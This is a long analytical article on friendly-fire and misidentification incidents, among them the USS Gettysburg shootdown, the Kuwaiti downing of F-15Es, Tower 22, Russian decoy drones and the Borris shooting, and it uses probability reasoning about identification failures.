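In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy jets over the Red Sea for anti-ship missiles, fired at both and destroyed one. The ship's equipment for reading transponder replies from friendly aircraft was unreliable, and the sailors on duty did not know it. The loss of the British Tornado in 2003 was similar, but the fault was in the aircraft, whose transponder had probably lost power.

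Fifteen months later, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, though much less evidence about that case is public. A third incident, at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, became known as a case of soldiers mistaking an enemy drone for a friendly one, but Army investigators later gave a different account.

### The night of 21 December 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg ran air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The group had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier to counter attacks by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement. The Gettysburg rejoined the group on 18 December, three days before the shootdown.

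The Navy released its 152-page investigation, heavily redacted, in December 2025. The timeline below mostly follows the account in Air Force Times and gives times in GMT. The local date in the Red Sea was already 22 December when the ship fired.

| Time (GMT) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier launches strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | The Link 16 data link goes down |
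| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles; commanders reassign some of the strike jets to air defence |
| Before 23:25 | The Gettysburg's watch team believes all friendly aircraft have landed; two returning Super Hornets carry the label "unknown", and the crew takes them for anti-ship missiles |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each jet, hitting the first |
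| Almost 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain has still not ordered anyone to stop firing |

The first target was a Super Hornet tanker approaching the carrier. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the tanker's two crew members saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was meant for a Houthi drone or missile. They ejected when it turned towards them, and rescuers recovered both. The second target, another Super Hornet, had refuelled from the tanker shortly before. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

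Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's military lawyer was the first to notice a problem on the group's own screens, where a track that the crew had identified as an enemy missile carried friendly symbols. Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but the battle watch captain gave no order for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

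The ship fired the two missiles about a minute apart, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second shot. The rest of the delay mainly endangered the third jet and anyone else still trying to land.

The crew had good reason to expect missiles, which were plainly far more common that night than on an ordinary one. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time, according to an official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Even so, in these disclosed engagements, two of the four objects the group took for anti-ship missiles and fired at were its own jets. Four is too few to give a reliable error rate, and the count may leave out shots that missed.

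### Safeguards that failed together

The Gettysburg had several ways to recognise a returning jet, and every one of them had a weakness that night.

| Safeguard | What it should have provided | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply from the jet | Several intermittent faults, unknown to the sailors on duty |
| Link 16 | The jet's own report of its position and identity | An outage of about three hours, after weeks of poor performance |
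| The ship's main radar | A continuous track of the jet | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
| E-2D radar aircraft | A second view from above | Trouble with its radar |
| The flight plan | A list of who was still in the air | The cruiser missed the planning, and the plan then changed |
| Other people | Somebody to object | Sailors and staff did not challenge the identification forcefully enough |

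Link 16 is an encrypted radio network on which ships and aircraft share data. A jet on the network regularly reports its position and identity, so a ship can identify it without querying it. The evening's long outage ended more than two hours before the Gettysburg fired, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Investigators also found numerous shorter outages in the preceding days and hours, and listed faulty reception of these position and identity reports among the ship's deficiencies.

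The flight plan was a form of procedural identification. Before the mission, the carrier's air wing prepared an air-defence briefing, but according to Air Force Times, the air-defence commander had not fully approved it and some units never received it. The Houthi attack then forced a change of plan. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators he was surprised to see strike jets reassigned to defence, and he called his superiors to say so. As the aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged.

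The belief that all the jets had landed was probably the most damaging error. It had the same effect as ruling out the airliners in the first section's example. If no friendly aircraft were in the air, an object flying towards the carrier was almost certainly a threat, and the missing identification seemed consistent with that.

Engineers add safeguards because several failures at once should be very unlikely. Suppose a ship has five, and each fails to recognise a friendly jet 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all five fail together with a probability of

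0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that on one night in 100 something puts all of them under strain, and each then fails half the time. The probability that all five fail for a given jet becomes

0.99 × 0.1⁵ + 0.01 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 1 in 3,100

Each safeguard's average failure rate has risen only from 10% to 10.4%, so someone testing them one at a time would see almost no difference. But the safeguards are more than 30 times as likely to all fail together.

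The returning aircraft caused some of the strain on the Gettysburg. The ship reduced its radar coverage because its own helicopter was landing while jets were also coming back. A jet on final approach flies straight towards the carrier, as an anti-ship missile would, so the safeguards were weak when friendly aircraft most resembled missiles. The fighting also changed the flight plan and tired the people tracking it. A news summary carried by Fine Day Radio says ships in the group had spent several hours defending themselves.

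### When the ship's own IFF is faulty

IFF and Link 16 can identify an aircraft only if it answers a query or reports its own presence. If the equipment fails on the aircraft or the ship, the ship receives no signal, just as it would from an enemy aircraft. The failure may not trigger an alarm, because receiving no signal is one of the normal results.

The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing in confusing ways without going completely dead. According to TWZ, watchstanders (the sailors on duty at the consoles) described old IFF data on the display, missing replies in the newest encrypted mode, and replies that the system did not match to the tracks shared between ships. An intermittent fault is harder to notice than a complete one because the equipment may be working when somebody checks it. Nobody had properly reported these faults up the chain of command, and the watchstanders on duty when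 the ship fired did not know that IFF was not working.

That ignorance matters because the strength of a missing reply as evidence that a track is hostile depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. Suppose that, on all the other evidence, a track is 20 times as likely to be friendly as hostile, and that hostile objects never give a valid reply. The table shows how a missing reply then changes the probability that the track is hostile.

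| Condition of the ship's IFF | Chance that a friendly jet seems silent | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability that the track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 2% | 50 | 71% |
| 10% chance that it has failed completely | 11.8% | 8.5 | 30% |
| Misses half of all replies | 50% | 2 | 9% |
| Failed completely | 100% | 1 | 5% |

A crew that believes its IFF is working would put the chance that the silent track is hostile at 71%. If the equipment in fact misses half of all replies, the right figure is 9%. Even a 10% suspicion of a fault should lower the crew's estimate to 30%, so hearing that the last watch had trouble is enough reason to be more cautious before anyone confirms a fault.

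A faulty receiver affects many aircraft at once, which makes the fault easier to detect. The Tornado's dead transponder silenced only that jet, and a cockpit warning could have alerted its pilot. Such a warning would not have helped the Super Hornets if their transponders were working. A ship's crew can check the ship's IFF against aircraft they have already identified. If 20 friendly jets are in the air and each appears silent 2% of the time, on average fewer than one will appear silent at any moment. If ten do, the receiver is almost certainly at fault.

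The check works best early in a mission, when many known aircraft are in view. By the time the Gettysburg fired, most of the jets had probably landed, so there were few left to compare. Intermittent faults also make the check unreliable, since a receiver that reads 20 replies at nine o'clock may miss one at eleven.

### Whether the captain had enough information

The investigators concluded that "the decision to shoot was wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to Hodges. The decision was also "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025, long before it published these findings.

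Investigators wrote that sailors and staff across the strike group had the information and time to prevent the shooting, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The sailors and staff failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up, and insisting, when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. The investigators also thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

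A captain may not have all the information "available" to him, though. The same investigators said that Hodges had little grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Admiral Fogarty cleared Captain Rogers of the Vincennes based on what Rogers's crew had told him. Rogers might well have failed too by the stricter standard of 2025.

The stricter standard seems better, at least for a captain who had weeks to learn the state of his ship. Hodges could not have repaired the IFF in the last minute, and someone who thinks an instrument works has no reason to discount it. But the investigators held that he could have understood and reduced the equipment and training problems beforehand, so part of the blame is for not knowing about them. How much he could have done is harder to judge, because the report is redacted and also describes decisions beyond his control.

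Several of those decisions concerned training. The Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. One strike group official complained that a joint exercise at sea had lasted just two days, too short to discover what did not work and try something else. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) puts this lack of joint training first among the causes and does not mention IFF or Link 16. Someone who read only that summary would think human error alone caused the shootdown.

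Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some responsibility. He wrote that he had not properly assessed the total risk that had built up in the strike group's equipment and proficiency. The whole strike group is probably the right level at which to look for joint failures, because a technician sees one faulty system and a training officer sees one inexperienced team, and each problem may be tolerable on its own.

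Breaking Defense also reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Vincennes's crew had relied on theirs too little, so general advice to trust the technology more, or to trust it less, would have helped one crew and harmed the other. Both crews needed to know how reliable a particular reading was at that moment.

### A fault across the fleet

The Navy found that the IFF problem extended well beyond the Gettysburg. It involved how IFF worked with other systems, and an official told TWZ and other reporters that it was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers. Another official said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on fixing deficiencies in the Aegis combat system. That sum covers more than IFF. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives.

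A crew unsure of an aircraft's identity can usually check with a neighbouring ship, but this helps less when both ships share a fault. If they run the same defective software and neither can read a jet's reply, the second failure adds little information. The Patriot batteries that shot down Lieutenant White's jet had a similar problem.

On the other hand, more than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting, and this was the only such shootdown the Navy had disclosed from it. A faulty IFF alone evidently does not often lead a ship to fire on its own aircraft. The other safeguards normally catch the error, and the fault may have survived for so long because nobody had an urgent reason to repair it while they did.

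Outsiders have little way to judge the Navy's fixes, because officials described spending and training courses but published no test results. One official told reporters that he could not say with full confidence that the Navy had addressed everything that might go wrong. The first official announcement mentioned the jet that the Gettysburg destroyed but omitted the one it narrowly missed. Some of the aircrew's accounts reached social media before the report came out, and investigators found that the aviators were upset because they saw no action to prevent a repeat.

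### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against countries across the Gulf. On the morning of 2 March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived.

The same day, U.S. Central Command confirmed in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during active combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Iran's armed forces claimed to have hit an American aircraft that crashed in Kuwait, but General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said hostile fire was not the cause, according to Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*.

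A U.S. official later told the Wall Street Journal that the pilot of one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the three jets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites separate unnamed sources who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and said that a ground-launched missile was no longer the leading theory. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises reports that the pilot was responding to Iranian drones entering Kuwaiti airspace.

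The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) overstates the conflict between the newspaper's version and CENTCOM's by calling them completely different. "Air defences" can include fighters as well as ground-based missiles, and CENTCOM did not say which it meant. It later declined to comment on the Kuwaiti jet because the investigation was still open.

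| Claim about the F-15Es | Support |
|---|---|
| Kuwaiti forces shot down all three by mistake | Confirmed by CENTCOM; Kuwait acknowledged the incident |
| At least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible | Several press reports citing unnamed people |
| One pilot fired all three missiles | One U.S. official, through the Wall Street Journal |
| The missiles were heat-seeking and came from behind | A former pilot's inference from the crews' survival |
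| The F-15Es' IFF was off or faulty | Unknown |

No published outcome has settled the matter. In late September, Valduga wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets only as losses to friendly fire reported by CENTCOM in March.

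The former pilot, an American who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine, found the shootdown perplexing. He said a pilot on air defence should first query the other aircraft's transponder and, if there is no friendly reply, go and look at it. An F-15E that is merely flying along has shown no hostile intent, he argued, even with its transponder off. If he is right, a transponder fault alone doesn't explain the shootdown, because a missing reply should have led to a visual check. Either the Kuwaiti pilot skipped that check or he looked and still misidentified the aircraft.

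If one pilot did fire all three missiles, the three losses were probably not separate errors. Someone who has decided that one aircraft in a group is hostile will tend to assume the others are too, a risk that American doctrine associates with "formation assessment". The case would therefore be weaker evidence about how often identification fails than three separate errors would be.

The defenders had also just missed an Iranian drone, which killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March. Radar did not detect it and no alarm sounded, according to an Army report described in Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine describes Kuwaiti forces as on edge the next morning. After a deadly miss, people may well require less evidence before firing, though nobody has shown that this affected the pilot. The strike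 was also a reason to look harder for drones, but not to think that a large twin-engine fighter was one.

Another suspected case of friendly fire followed the F-15E loss later in the war. Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, reports a preliminary belief that a second American fighter shot down the F-16 lost on 4 December.

### What happened at Tower 22

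Friendly aircraft were taken for enemies over Kuwait, but the attack on the Tower 22 outpost in north-eastern Jordan at first seemed to involve the opposite mistake. On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit the outpost, killing three American soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day, two officials told The New York Times that the defenders had mistaken the drone for an American surveillance drone returning to the base at about the same time (*Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*).

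Other officials soon described preliminary findings that undermined this account. They believed the drone had flown too low for radar to detect, according to reporting carried by UAS Vision. If so, there was no track for anyone to mislabel.

The Army's completed investigation supports neither version fully. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report, which is more than 4,500 pages long, but the Army withheld over half of it. At 5:30 a.m. the soldiers in the operations centre were watching an American drone finish its flight. A minute later, their screen signalled an unknown object approaching from the south. They kept their attention and their main camera on the friendly drone as it landed, and the attacking drone struck at 5:35.

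Investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft", so the radar apparently did detect something that nobody assessed. The soldiers, however, said they had not seen the drone on their screens, and recalled two objects that they judged to be birds or too far away to matter. One of those could have been the drone, in which case the crew did misidentify it, but as a bird rather than an American aircraft. The radars could not help them decide because they did not classify objects.

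Only the timing in the first account has held up. The returning drone probably distracted the soldiers, rather than leading them to mistake the attacker for it. The investigators thought the militants might have expected this distraction, but did not establish that they had.

The crew of the Gettysburg took an unknown object flying towards the carrier to be a missile, while the crew at Tower 22 treated one flying towards the base as nothing significant. "Unknown" means only that nobody has identified the object, so the label justified neither conclusion.

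The soldiers in Jordan also had a much easier decision than Hodges. Their base had no weapon that could shoot down a drone, only electronic systems meant to disable or divert one, but they could have told everybody to take cover. By the formula in the first section, suppose that leaving people asleep during an attack is 1,000 times as bad as waking them for nothing. The warning is then worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack exceeds

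1 / (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

About 90 minutes earlier, an intelligence report had warned that militias were discussing an attack in the area. An unidentified object heading for the base after such a report seems likely to have passed that threshold. The threshold cannot stay so low that every bird sets off an alarm, because people stop running to bunkers after enough false alarms, but in this case four minutes was enough time to sound the alarm.

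The investigators found that the soldiers were unsure who could give the order. An enlisted leader, not an officer, ran the night shift, and the crew did not feel it had the authority to make important decisions. The Army then cut the shift from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders to the base and added training. These changes make it more likely that somebody will examine an unknown object, but they do not make a radar able to classify one. Before the attack, the Army's regional command had turned down a request for a radar that was better at detecting drones.

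## Decoy drones over Ukraine and civil aircraft mistaken for drones

Ukrainian air defences have to assess several hundred drones on an average day, some of them decoys, whereas the soldiers at Tower 22 failed to assess one. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said Russia launched more than 4,000 jet-powered drones and 4,740 propeller-driven ones in October 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. That is about 280 a day.

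A defender with cheap interceptors can reasonably shoot at drones that are probably decoys, which removes much of the decoys' value. But firing so readily is dangerous when aircraft carrying people are also in the sky. In Denmark, soldiers fired at a supposed drone, possibly while an airliner was passing overhead. In Russia, air defences have reportedly shot down aircraft mistaken for drones.

### Gerberas and Parodiyas among the Shaheds

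Russia's best-known long-range attack drone is the propeller-driven Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia calls the Geran-2. Russia first used it against Ukraine in September 2022 and added a faster, jet-powered version in January 2024, according to *«Шахед», «Гербера» і «Пародія»*, a June 2026 article from Ukraine's state news agency, Укрінформ.

Two other drones help to overload the defences. The Gerbera, built of plywood and foam, imitates the Shahed. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, says it costs tens of times less than the Shahed, according to Українська правда's *ГУР показало "розпаковку" російського дрона "Гербера"* (2024). HUR calls the Parodiya, another imitator, one of the main decoys in Russian attacks.

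Ukrainian intelligence estimated that about half of the more than 2,000 drones Russia launched in October 2024 were decoys. Ukraine is well placed to judge this because it can examine the wreckage, but it is also a party to the war. That share may no longer apply, since the total for October 2026 was more than four times as high. The spokesman's figures separate jet-powered drones from propeller-driven ones, but not armed drones from decoys.

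Colonel Oleksandr Zaruba, who studies Russian weapons for the Ukrainian military, told Ukrinform that Russia uses large numbers of cheap drones to exhaust Ukraine's air defence. A missile fired at a Gerbera cannot be used against a Shahed, and a crew busy with one target may miss another. Some Gerberas also carry cameras, which HUR says can be used to find air-defence positions and record where other drones hit, so even an unarmed Gerbera can do harm if the defenders let it pass.

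### What radar, sound and cameras can separate

Speed is the easiest difference to measure. The jet-powered drones reach up to 600 km/h, according to The Kyiv Independent. HUR's database entry, War & Sanctions' *Gerbera* (2025), lists a top speed of 160 km/h for the original Gerbera. Radar should easily distinguish the two after tracking them for a minute, and a jet also sounds different from a propeller.

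The propeller-driven Shahed is harder to distinguish from the Gerbera, the decoy that imitates it. The original Gerbera has a wingspan of 1.8 metres, against about 2.5 for the Shahed, so a camera could show which is which at close range in good light. Radar indicates size less directly, because the strength of a reflection also depends on an object's shape, its material and its angle to the radar. Microphones can pick up an engine, but two small piston engines may sound much alike at a distance.

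None of these sensors can show what is inside a drone. A warhead's weight affects how the drone climbs and turns, but so do fuel and wind. Telling warheads from balloons in space poses the same problem, but over Ukraine the air makes heavy and light objects behave differently throughout the flight.

### From decoy to armed drone

By November 2024, HUR was saying that the Gerbera could carry a warhead as well as serve as a decoy. OSMP's *Gerbera series*, an entry in an open database of munitions, describes the drone as mainly a decoy or reconnaissance aircraft, but says some variants carry a warhead of a few kilograms. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Intercepts Russian Gerbera Drone* mentions reports that Gerberas involved in incidents in Poland sometimes carried up to five kilograms of explosives.

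In August 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on defence technology, reported a much larger version of the Gerbera, according to NV's *Увеличенная версия* (2026). HUR published a description on 2 November and called it the Gerbera-2. It has a wingspan of 3 metres and a range of 1,200 km, twice that of the original. HUR also said that a Gerbera-2 with a warhead had turned up on Poland's Baltic coast in mid-September.

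The Gerbera-2 that HUR examined had a 10 kg warhead, according to a HUR statement that UNN's *Russia is using new "Gerbera" with extended range* quotes at length. News reports often give 25 kg, which the statement lists as the maximum that Russia claims. Both figures reach the public through Ukrainian intelligence, but a warhead found in recovered wreckage is better evidence than Russia's claim.

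The Gerbera-2 is slightly wider than a Shahed, so a defender who learned to dismiss anything smaller than a Shahed cannot identify it by that rule. Even a defender who recognises it as a Gerbera still knows little about whether it is armed.

If a camera and its software identify every drone's type correctly, and 20% of Gerberas carry a warhead, a drone labelled a Gerbera still has a 20% chance of being armed. HUR has not disclosed the real share, and Russia can change it from one night to the next by arming more Gerberas.

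Arming some of the decoys has much the same effect as antisimulation. The defender can no longer ignore the empty drones, so even those help the attacker. Armed decoys also remain dangerous on the ground, because a farmer or police officer who assumes a Gerbera is a foam dummy may walk up to one carrying explosives.

### Imitation missiles on real attack drones

Russia has also put imitation weapons on real attack drones. In December 2025, HUR said Russia had adapted the R-60, a Soviet-era air-to-air missile, for the Geran-2, according to UNITED24 Media's *HUR Confirms Russia Upgraded Geran-2 Drones With Missiles to Target Ukrainian Jets*. A drone armed with one can threaten the aircraft sent to shoot it down. By June 2026, Ukrinform was reporting that Geran-2s had carried real and imitation missiles.

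Beskrestnov described the imitations in *Russians mount missile decoys on Shahed drones to mislead Ukraine’s air defense*, an undated article from the Ukrainian site Censor.NET. He thought army aviation knew how to respond, but he was more worried about the many interceptor units in different services, because "everyone will try to destroy such an 'important' target". He said that finding ways to tell the fake missiles from real ones was a current priority, which suggests that the defenders did not yet have a dependable one.

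A drone carrying a fake missile may well be both a decoy and a threat, because it may be an ordinary Shahed with a live warhead. A team that shoots it down has therefore not wasted its shot, but if three teams chase the same drone, two others can get through. Commanders could prevent much of this by assigning one team to each drone, even without knowing which missiles are real. Whether a missile is real matters more to a helicopter crew, which either risks its life or stays away from a drone it could have destroyed.

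### What a cheap interceptor changes

Ukraine also uses interceptor drones, small aircraft that destroy attack drones. The first section's rule for when to fire shows why their price matters so much. Here a false alarm costs the price of the shot, and a miss costs the damage less that price, so the defender should fire when

p > price of the shot / damage

If the weapon hits only a fraction h of the time, the shot prevents less damage on average, and the rule becomes

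p > price of the shot / (h × damage)

The table uses invented round prices to compare a guided missile that costs $500,000 and hits 90% of the time with an interceptor drone that costs $5,000 and hits half the time. In this example, an armed Shahed that gets through does $1 million of damage, and an armed Gerbera does $100,000.

| Weapon | Lowest probability worth a shot, if an armed drone would do $1 million of damage | The same, for $100,000 of damage |
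|---|---|---|
| Guided missile | 56% | Never worth it |
| Interceptor drone | 1% | 10% |

If half of all drones are decoys, as Ukrainian intelligence estimated for October 2024, a missile is not quite worth firing at an unidentified drone. An interceptor drone is worth launching even if 98 of every 100 drones are decoys. If the defender recognises the drone as a Gerbera and thinks 20% of Gerberas are armed, it is still reasonable to launch an interceptor but not to fire a missile.

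A defender can also make up for the interceptor's poorer aim by trying again after a miss. With up to three attempts at each drone, the chance of a hit rises to 87.5%, and the defender uses an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 interceptors per drone. Against 100 drones, the interceptors would cost $875,000, while 100 missiles would cost $50 million and destroy only slightly more drones.

The calculation also affects whether decoys are worth building. Robitaille's test was that a decoy must cost less than the enemy spends destroying it. That means less than $500,000 against the missile in the example, and less than $8,750 against the interceptors. A Gerbera may still pass, and it uses up a crew's time whatever the interceptor costs. Three attempts take longer than one, and several hundred drones in a night could leave the defender short of trained crews long before it ran out of money.

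Interceptor drones also cannot replace missiles everywhere. Ukraine's Defence Ministry has described one that flies at 350 km/h, according to Укрінформ. If it starts 10 km behind a Gerbera flying at 160 km/h, it catches up in about three minutes. It could not catch a jet-powered drone flying at 600 km/h from behind, so its crew would have to launch it from ahead of the target and would probably get only one attempt. Nearly half of the drones in the October 2026 count were jet-powered. Against those, defenders may need a faster and more expensive weapon, so it again matters whether the target is armed.

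Shooting down the slower drones is cheap enough that the defender can fire without knowing whether the target is armed. The low price limits the money wasted on unarmed drones, but the target remains unidentified. Firing on this basis makes sense only if every object in that part of the sky is either a drone or something of no value.

### What the cameras and processors are known to do

Software that recognised targets reliably would reduce the need to guess, but much of the public evidence is about hardware. HUR says the Gerbera-2 it examined had a rear-facing camera for spotting interceptors and a new video-processing unit. Ukrinform lists artificial intelligence among the upgrades to the Shahed. OSMP has independently documented a camera on a Gerbera.

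A camera and a processor in the wreckage show that a drone could collect and analyse images, but not how often its software would detect an interceptor or mistake a bird for one. The Gerbera-2 also carries a modem, so the images might be sent to a person instead of being analysed on board. HUR's description gives no error rates, which would be very hard to measure from a crashed drone.

The ministry's figure for its interceptor is a similar kind of claim, since top speed doesn't show whether the aircraft can recognise what it is chasing. A useful test would mix armed drones, decoys and light aircraft in proportions that the maker had not chosen, and count the errors of each kind. In the American missile-defence tests, by contrast, the tester chose the decoys. Beskrestnov's remark about the fake missiles may be more informative, because an official has little reason to invent a weakness in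 his own side's defences.

An interceptor with a camera may still help if an operator steers it and can call off the attack, because the operator gets a closer view as it approaches the target, before anyone has to decide. A person watching a radar track from the ground doesn't get that view. But using it takes seconds that the operator may not have, and somebody must have told the operator that the object might not be a drone.

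### When the false alarm has people in it

The rule changes once a track might be an aircraft with people aboard. Let a be the probability that it is one, and L the cost of shooting it down. The defender should then fire only when

h × p × damage > price of the shot + h × a × L

Suppose a slow track has a 10% chance of being an armed drone and a 1% chance of being a light aircraft. With the interceptor and the $1 million of damage from the example, firing prevents $50,000 of damage on average. If L is $20 million, a crude stand-in for two lives, firing also causes an expected loss of $100,000. The expected loss would outweigh the benefit even if the $5,000 interceptor were free.

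So the cheaper the weapon, the more the decision depends on *a*, which the defender cannot look up in a price list. A defender used to firing at 1% because the shots are cheap may keep doing so where *a* is no longer close to zero.

### Forty-three shots at Borris

On the evening of 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers fired 43 shots at what they believed was a drone. They were guarding a camp at Borris, in western Denmark, where Ukrainians were training. Reports of unknown drones, first over Copenhagen Airport and then over Danish military sites, had begun less than a week earlier.

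The military first said the shooting happened at 20:20. It said the soldiers had seen an object 150 to 200 metres up, about ten minutes after an airliner passed over, according to Swissinfo's *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe*, an Agence France-Presse story. The chief of defence said no shots had been fired at a manned aircraft.

The Danish broadcaster TV 2 then found witnesses who had heard the shots earlier. *‘They just shot at a plane’* (sUAS News, 2026) summarises TV 2's evidence. *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (B.T., 2026) reports that the army withdrew its timeline on 1 October 2026. The table combines the two sets of evidence.

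| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | A witness sees an aircraft |
| 20:06 | A soldier records a video, just before the shots by his own estimate |
| 20:06 to 20:07 | Flight data place a Widerøe Dash 8-400 airliner over the camp |
| 20:06 to 20:08 | The army's revised time for the 43 shots |
| 20:07:57 | Somebody makes a phone call, after the shots in the army's view |
| 20:09 | A resident writes in a message, "They just shot at a plane over the Borris camp" |
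| 20:15 | The witness from 20:05 calls the police |
| 20:20 | The army's original time for the shots |

The military now accepts that it cannot rule out that the shots were fired while the airliner was passing. It had worked out a time of 20:06 to 20:08 before it published the later time in November 2025, and B.T. says the new account does not explain why the military changed its mind.

Major General Peter Boysen, the head of the army, still believes the soldiers fired at several flying objects that were probably drones. The soldiers say they are certain of it, and that they fired in a completely different direction from the airliner. Boysen also says they could not have hit the airliner. Their ammunition could reach a height of about 1,900 metres, while the airliner was at 2,100 metres and never came within about 2,700 metres of them. The flight data TV 2 used showed it higher, at 2,800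 metres.

Those distances are good evidence that the bullets could not reach the passengers, but much weaker evidence about what the soldiers were aiming at, because a person who mistakes a distant object for a near one may well fire at something out of range. How wide an object looks depends on its real width divided by its distance. A Dash 8-400, with a wingspan of about 28 metres, looks as wide at 2,700 metres as a 1.8-metre drone does at 175 metres, and 175 metres is within the range of heights in the soldiers' first account. The airliner's movement would be just as misleading, because at 400 km/h and that distance it crosses the sky at the same rate as the nearer drone would at 26 km/h.

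The shooting took place about an hour after sunset, when the soldiers would have seen mainly lights. Two residents remembered seeing an object with flashing lights just before they heard the shots. That fits an airliner, although some drones have flashing lights too.

This does not prove that the soldiers fired at the airliner. There were other reasons to expect drones. The Danish government and military confirmed in June 2026 that drones of unknown origin had flown over the country the previous autumn, and *Forsvaret indrømmer* (Lassen, 2026) reports that Boysen stands by sightings over the camp on 24, 25 and 28 September. The soldiers may have fired at a real drone while an airliner crossed another part of the sky. But the ten-minute gap, which was the best evidence against a mix-up, no longer holds.

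Expectation also affected the military's reports. The Danish broadcaster DR obtained military documents from those weeks in which every special report was at first headed "drone incidents", even when nobody had confirmed a drone. Some of the sightings turned out to be something else, according to Європейська правда's *ЗМІ* (2026). An officer who read ten such reports could easily conclude that there had been ten drones. The military has since written training material on how to observe and report possible drones. At Borris, anyone with a phone could have found the airliner on a public flight-tracking site.

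### The light aircraft near Kolomna

At about 15:30 on 20 March 2026, a private Alto NG light aircraft crashed near Kolomna, south-east of Moscow, killing both people aboard. Russia's Federal Air Transport Agency confirmed the crash and the deaths in a statement that appears in Russian Aviation's *Private plane crashes in Moscow Region killing two people* (2026).

The claim that air defences shot down the aircraft began with unnamed sources. A Telegram channel, MNS, said that Russian crews had mistaken the aircraft for a Ukrainian drone, and another channel, ASTRA, repeated this, according to Ukrinform's *Light aircraft crashes near Moscow*. The independent Russian outlet Mediazona later identified the pilot as the aviation blogger Pavel Koshkin. Analysts who studied the wreckage thought a Russian Tor surface-to-air missile system had probably hit it, according to Kyiv Post's *Russian Influencer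 Killed After Air Defenses Mistook his Plane for Ukrainian Drone*, which draws on Mediazona.

A fellow blogger, Igor Volkov, said that Koshkin always flew with his transponder on and a flight plan filed. If he did so that day, the air-defence crew could have identified the aircraft by asking the civil controllers. But Volkov lives in France and was describing Koshkin's habits, not this particular flight. Kyiv Post adds that the crash site is close to a factory that makes Iskander missiles, and that Russia reported intercepting 27 drones near Moscow "that night", though the aircraft came down in the middle of the afternoon.

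This evidence makes a shootdown the most likely explanation, but no official body has confirmed it. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates crashes in Russia, opened a case on the accident but had not published its findings by late May, according to Hromadske, a Ukrainian news outlet.

Similar errors had happened before. In November 2024, guards at an oil refinery in Salavat fired on an Antonov An-2 biplane carrying three people, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Air Defense Fires on Civilian Plane* (2024). The aircraft had clearance and was flying at about 300 metres with its lights on. Air defences in the Murmansk region also mistook a light aircraft for a drone and fired at it, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Fly for cover* (2025). The same article mentions the Azerbaijan Airlines flight that Russian air defences shot down by mistake near Grozny in December 2024,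 killing 38 people.

### Taking the look-alikes out of the sky

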